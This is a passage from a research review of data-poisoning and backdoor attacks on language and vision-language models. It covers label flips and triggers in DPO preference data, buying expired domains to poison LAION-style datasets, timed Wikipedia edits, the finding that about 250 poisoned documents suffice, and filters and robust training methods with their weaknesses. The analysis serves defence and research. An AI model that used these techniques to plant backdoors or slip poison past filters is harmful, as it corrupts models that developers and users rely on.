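Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They asked how many new preference pairs an attacker must add to steer a log-linear model to a chosen target. The further the target is from the reference model, they conclude, the less susceptible DPO is relative to RLHF with a separate reward model. The reason is a lower bound on the number of added pairs that DPO requires:

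$$n_{\text{added}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 - n$$

Here n is the number of existing pairs, ε' is the permitted error, ξ is a constant of about 0.28, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving the weights away from the reference model. The required number of pairs grows with the square of the distance.

This is weak evidence against the Maryland result. Nika and colleagues note that if the first term is smaller than n, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Standard DPO has no such penalty on the weights (λ = 0), so the bound is always negative. Their attacker also wants to reproduce an entire target model, whereas a backdoor only has to change answers to prompts that contain the trigger.

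Yang and colleagues studied flips of existing labels, which is closer to the Maryland attack. Each flip has a fixed effect in a log-linear model, so the attacker must find a small set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. This is computationally hard in general. They also derived conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed, for instance when the individual effects are too weak or point in too many different directions to add up to the desired change.

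They tested two search methods on small samples from a Stanford preference dataset. In one test, they flipped 7 of 50 comparisons and gave the methods only the resulting target. Both methods found exactly those 7 flips, and a model retrained on the flipped data ended up much closer to the target than to the clean model. An attacker who knows the data and the model can therefore search efficiently for useful flips, at least at this scale. But the test was set up so that a solution with 7 flips existed, so it can't show how few flips a real attacker would need.

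### Later experiments on DPO

The Maryland group tested only models of about 7 billion parameters. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion, mostly using DPO. One of their attacks closely resembles the Maryland backdoor. It adds a trigger to the prompt and flips the label in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. When the trigger appeared, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale, depending on the model tested, while honesty fell by at most 12.

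Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, which is true of their other attack, which rewrites preferred responses to mention a brand or a political topic. In the label-flip attack, the larger models did worse in every family tested at more than one size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average loss across the four qualities rose from 16 points for the smallest model to 33 for the largest. Larger models may have lost more because they started with higher scores, but these results give no reason to expect size to protect them.

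They also varied the poison rate in the brand attack from 0.01% to 5% of a larger Anthropic dataset. The logarithm of how often the model mentioned the brand rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but their own fitted curves suggest otherwise. For Llama 3 8B and the brand Tesla, the fit is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

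where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poison rate. This gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a rate of 0.5%, and 79% at a rate of 5%. Almost all of the effect comes at the upper end. The fits are rough, and the one for "Trump" on the same model gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a rate of 3%. Still, the pattern agrees with the Maryland results for random poison, which did little below 1% on Llama 2 and Mistral.

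The choice of trigger can matter as much as the poison rate. At a 3% poison rate, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla about 6% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary conversational question, and 97% of the time when it was a word that didn't fit the context. The poison rate needed with one trigger may therefore be a poor guide to the rate needed with another.

Wu, Hong and colleagues found a different obstacle for the attacker in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). They used DPO to try to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI, poisoning 10% of the preference pairs and training for one pass. Afterwards, Pythia-2.8B gave the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, Pythia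 produced the negative view only 30% of the time, and Qwen only 7%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains only the relative preference between two responses. For example, if training lowers the probability of the attacker's response from 0.001 to 0.0005 and that of the alternative from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attacker's response becomes five times as likely as the alternative, but only half as likely as it was before. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap in PPO, where the reward model was much easier to poison than the language model.

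The Maryland results don't have this problem, because Pathmanathan and colleagues scored the models' generated text. Their attack may also be easier, since it weakens a model's restraint, while Wu and colleagues tried to add an opinion that nobody had asked for. The Maryland attack also benefited from selected pairs, a fixed trigger and up to five passes over the data. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the gap between 30% and 7% may be weak evidence of a difference between the two models.

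## What the results mean for collecting and checking training data

Developers usually train models on data that other people collected, such as images from the web, shared fine-tuning examples and preference labels from outside annotators. An attacker could tamper with any of these, and a check that detects tampering in one may miss it in another.

### Where poisoned data could enter

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domain names and putting any picture at the listed addresses. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million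 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied.

The new owner of a domain can replace its images but can't change the captions. That rules out attacks that need a false caption, but Shadowcast's label attack uses a true caption with an altered image. An attacker could look for an expired domain that used to host photos of Biden and replace them with altered versions that an image encoder represents much like photos of Trump. Xu and colleagues didn't test this route. It would probably work only if the developer used the images to fine-tune a model with a frozen encoder, because an encoder that is still being trained can undo the resemblance.

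Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison copies of Wikipedia. The official snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Editors revert vandalism on the live site within a few minutes on average, but the attacker's edit stays in the snapshot. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

The researchers recommend that maintainers guard against swapped images by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends it too. But the hash changes even when a website harmlessly resizes or re-encodes a picture, so a developer who discards every mismatch loses some good data. Hashes also can't help if the image was already poisoned when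 the maintainer first collected it. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert malicious ones.

Xu and colleagues assumed that a Shadowcast attacker would contribute poisoned data for fine-tuning. The attacker supplies both the image and the caption, so a hash would only confirm that the developer had received the poisoned data unchanged.

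The Maryland backdoor in preference labelling requires an attacker who can both flip labels and add a trigger to the prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues stress the need to protect prompts from tampering when developers collect preferences, and their results support this, because attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. Annotators normally only need to choose between two responses, so a developer can keep its own copy of every prompt and accept only their choices. An attacker might still use a phrase that already occurs in some prompts as the trigger, but would then have far fewer pairs to choose from.

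### Why a percentage can mislead

Shadowcast's 50 poisoned images equaled 1.4% of the 3,500 clean pairs, and the 212 flipped preference pairs were 0.5% of 42,537. Both attacks used few examples, but the datasets were also small. If an attack always needed 0.5% of the data, poisoning a pretraining dataset of 100 million documents would take 500,000 documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows in this way. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more data, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) at the standard setting. The poisoned documents taught the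 models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. But the extra clean data was all harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor,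 but it didn't test what would happen if the developer added many more refusals.

The distinction matters for Shadowcast because the attack has no trigger, so its poisons compete directly with clean examples of the same subject. If one clean image in 1,000 shows Trump, a set of 3,500 clean images will contain three or four of him, and 50 poisons will outnumber them. In a set of one million, the clean images of him will outnumber the poisons 20 to 1. For this attack, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples of the subject is probably a better guide than the number of poisons or their percentage of the whole dataset.

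The effect of dataset size is less clear for preference data. Pathmanathan and colleagues used one dataset at one size, so their results don't show whether 212 pairs would still be enough in a set ten times as large.

An attacker also faces different problems in pretraining and fine-tuning. Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in pretraining data, but a backdoor planted there has to survive all the later training. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive instruction tuning and safety training. Fine-tuning data is harder to access, although developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. There is also less training afterwards to remove the poison.

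Percentages remain useful for working out how hard poison is to find. If poisoned examples make up a share r of the data and a reviewer reads n examples at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example, a random sample needs about 3/r examples, where r is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.5%, that is 600 preference pairs, which one person could read in a few days. For the 250 poisoned documents in the largest pretraining run, it is about 1.9 million documents, if clean documents are as long as poisoned ones. So a larger dataset may make a backdoor much harder to find without making it harder to plant.

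A reviewer may notice an odd phrase at the end of a prompt, but flipped labels and Shadowcast images are harder to spot. If the developer has recorded who supplied each example, finding one poisoned example allows them to check everything else from the same source.

### What automatic filters caught

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several automatic filters on preference data in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Most of these methods come from image classification, and they worked poorly here:

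- **Spectral filtering** finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the examples vary most, then removes the 10% that lie furthest along it. In image classifiers, this often separates out the poison. In Mistral, poisoned and clean pairs stayed mixed together.
- **Gradient clustering** groups examples by the change each would make to the model's last layer. The clusters that consisted mostly of poison held only one to five pairs, so removing them would have achieved almost nothing.
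- **High-loss filtering** removes the 10% of examples that the model fits worst, on the theory that false labels are hard to learn. It missed most of the poison.
- **Low-loss filtering** removes the examples that the model fits best. It caught about 60% of the pairs the attacker had chosen by DPO score, but failed to find random or gradient-selected poison efficiently.

Low-loss filtering plausibly worked because the model had already learned the backdoor. The DPO score selects pairs whose responses a clean model can easily tell apart. Once the model has learned to reverse its preference when the trigger is present, it probably fits these pairs especially well.

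Catching 60% of the poisoned pairs may still leave too many. At a poison rate of 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, about 850 would remain, four times as many as in the 0.5% attack. The researchers measured how much poison the filters found but didn't report how a model trained on the filtered data behaved. An attacker who expected this filter could also switch to another selection method, though the attack would be somewhat weaker.

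Huang's group had more success with a filter designed for one attack. In *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants a model to reproduce a copyrighted passage that is not in its training data. Each poisoned text contains a few consecutive words from the passage, and the model learns to join these fragments. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data was about as effective as adding 30 exact copies of the passage.

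A standard filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, couldn't separate the poison from ordinary text. But many of the poisoned texts share short phrases. The group's filter, ParrotTrap, gives each text a score x, the largest number such that at least x of its three-word phrases each appear in at least x other texts. It then removes the texts with high scores.

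The ParrotTrap filter removed over 85% of the poison while discarding less than 20% of the clean data, but only for the stronger versions of the attack, which use fragments of five to seven words. It was less effective against shorter fragments. The fine-tuning set had about 40,000 texts, so at a 2% poison rate the filter could discard up to 8,000 clean texts to remove about 680 poisoned ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing the fragments.

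A similar search for repeated phrases could find a fixed trigger in preference data, but it would be less useful against the varied triggers that Huang's group later developed in *AdvBDGen*.

### Poisoned images with correct preference labels

*DPOison-VL*, from October 2026, combines the two Maryland attacks and makes label checks much less useful. Jian and Yang poison the preference pairs that developers use to train VLMs, but change only the images. For example, the image shows Biden, the chosen response names Biden and the rejected one names Trump. A reviewer who reads both responses will agree with the label, because it is correct. The small changes to the image are designed so that training on the pair pushes the model towards calling Trump "Biden". Unlike feature collision, the method directly targets the update to the model's weights, so the attacker needs a copy of the pre-DPO model.

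They tested three changes on Qwen3-VL-2B, using a clean set of 12,283 preference pairs. Poison rates are percentages of that set, so 2% is about 246 pairs.

| Intended change | Poison rate | *DPOison-VL* | Flipped labels | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump to Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 12.5% |
| Red car to blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 1.8% |
| Red traffic light to green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 2.2% |

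The altered images worked about as well as flipped labels. Jian and Yang suggest that feature collision did badly because answers differ in finer ways than the categories of a classifier. But if the features of a Biden image had matched those of a Trump photo perfectly, preferring "Biden" for that image would have been equivalent to flipping the label on the Trump photo, which worked 83.8% of the time. So the features probably weren't close enough, or didn't stay close during training.

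The attack was weaker when the attacker made the images with one model and the developer trained another. Images made for Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded 12.5% to 59% of the time on three other models. The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is limited, since it comes from image-similarity measures and an AI judge rather than human reviewers.

Ordinary image processing gave uneven protection. After random resizing or cropping, the Trump-to-Biden attack still reached about 90% success at a 3% poison rate, and the traffic-light attack did about as well at 4%. JPEG compression kept the car-colour attack weak even at higher poison rates, but the other two attacks still worked when the poison rate was high enough.

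Three filters that look for unusual images also failed. The best found 12.9% of the poison when it removed 10% of the data, barely better than removing images at random. The other two found less than 1%, far worse than random, so the poisoned images looked more typical than the clean ones, perhaps because they all showed cars or traffic lights. A filter that looked for dense groups of similar images might do better, but Jian and Yang didn't test one.

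### Training methods that tolerate flipped labels

Developers could instead change the training method so that a limited number of false labels does little damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on their earlier result that flipping a pair in a log-linear model shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, βv. This shift is the same size whichever response the label favours, so a developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false.

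Their simplest method, trimming, removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, where K is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. Let N be the number of pairs, s₁ to s_K the sizes of the shifts for the removed pairs, and δ the largest shift among the pairs that remain. For any set of at most K flips, the error in the gradient, compared with ordinary DPO on clean data, is at most

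$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term is the harm from discarding honest data, and the second is the harm from flips that remain after trimming. Trimming reduces the second term but increases the first, so it can do harm if there was little poison to begin with.

In the main tests, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Some versions add a penalty for moving the weights away from the reference model.

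| Training method | Random flips | Largest possible shifts | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

An older method that corrects for random errors was the best defence against random flips but by far the worst against the targeted attack. A developer who prepares for careless annotators may therefore become more vulnerable to malicious ones. Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, but it made results slightly worse against the targeted attack. Most of the benefit against that attack came from the penalty.

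These defences are poorly suited to the Maryland attack. In a smaller test with 5% of labels flipped, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did, on all three datasets. Yang and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 5%, while the backdoor used 0.5%. They also didn't test triggers, and they used log-linear models and a small neural network instead of full language models.

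Developers can avoid preference labels when a program can check the answer, as it can for many mathematics and coding problems. Annotators then have no labels to flip, but an attacker could still tamper with the problems, the reference answers or the checking program. It's also hard to write a rule that decides whether an answer is harmful, so preference data will probably remain useful for the kind of training that the Maryland group attacked.

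### Checking answers as well as data

Huang argues that attackers can exploit safety alignment and that static defences aren't enough. She thinks safety training doesn't generalise well enough to new attacks, and that small changes to a prompt can defeat fixed filters. She favours defences that adapt while the model is in use, and her group has built one in which several AI agents screen requests and answers. Most of her argument concerns jailbreaks, but the filter tests on poisoned data are consistent with it, since each filter that worked depended on a pattern an attacker could avoid.

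Screening answers can also miss the effects of poisoning. It might stop a backdoored model from giving instructions for a crime, but a wrong answer such as "This is Joe Biden" contains nothing harmful, so a screener has to identify the photo correctly to notice the mistake. The agents in Huang's system all run on the same language model, so if that model has a backdoor, the trigger could affect the screeners too.

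Data checks also have an advantage over defences against jailbreaks. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. A developer that keeps its training data and records where each example came from can search it again whenever someone discovers a new attack.
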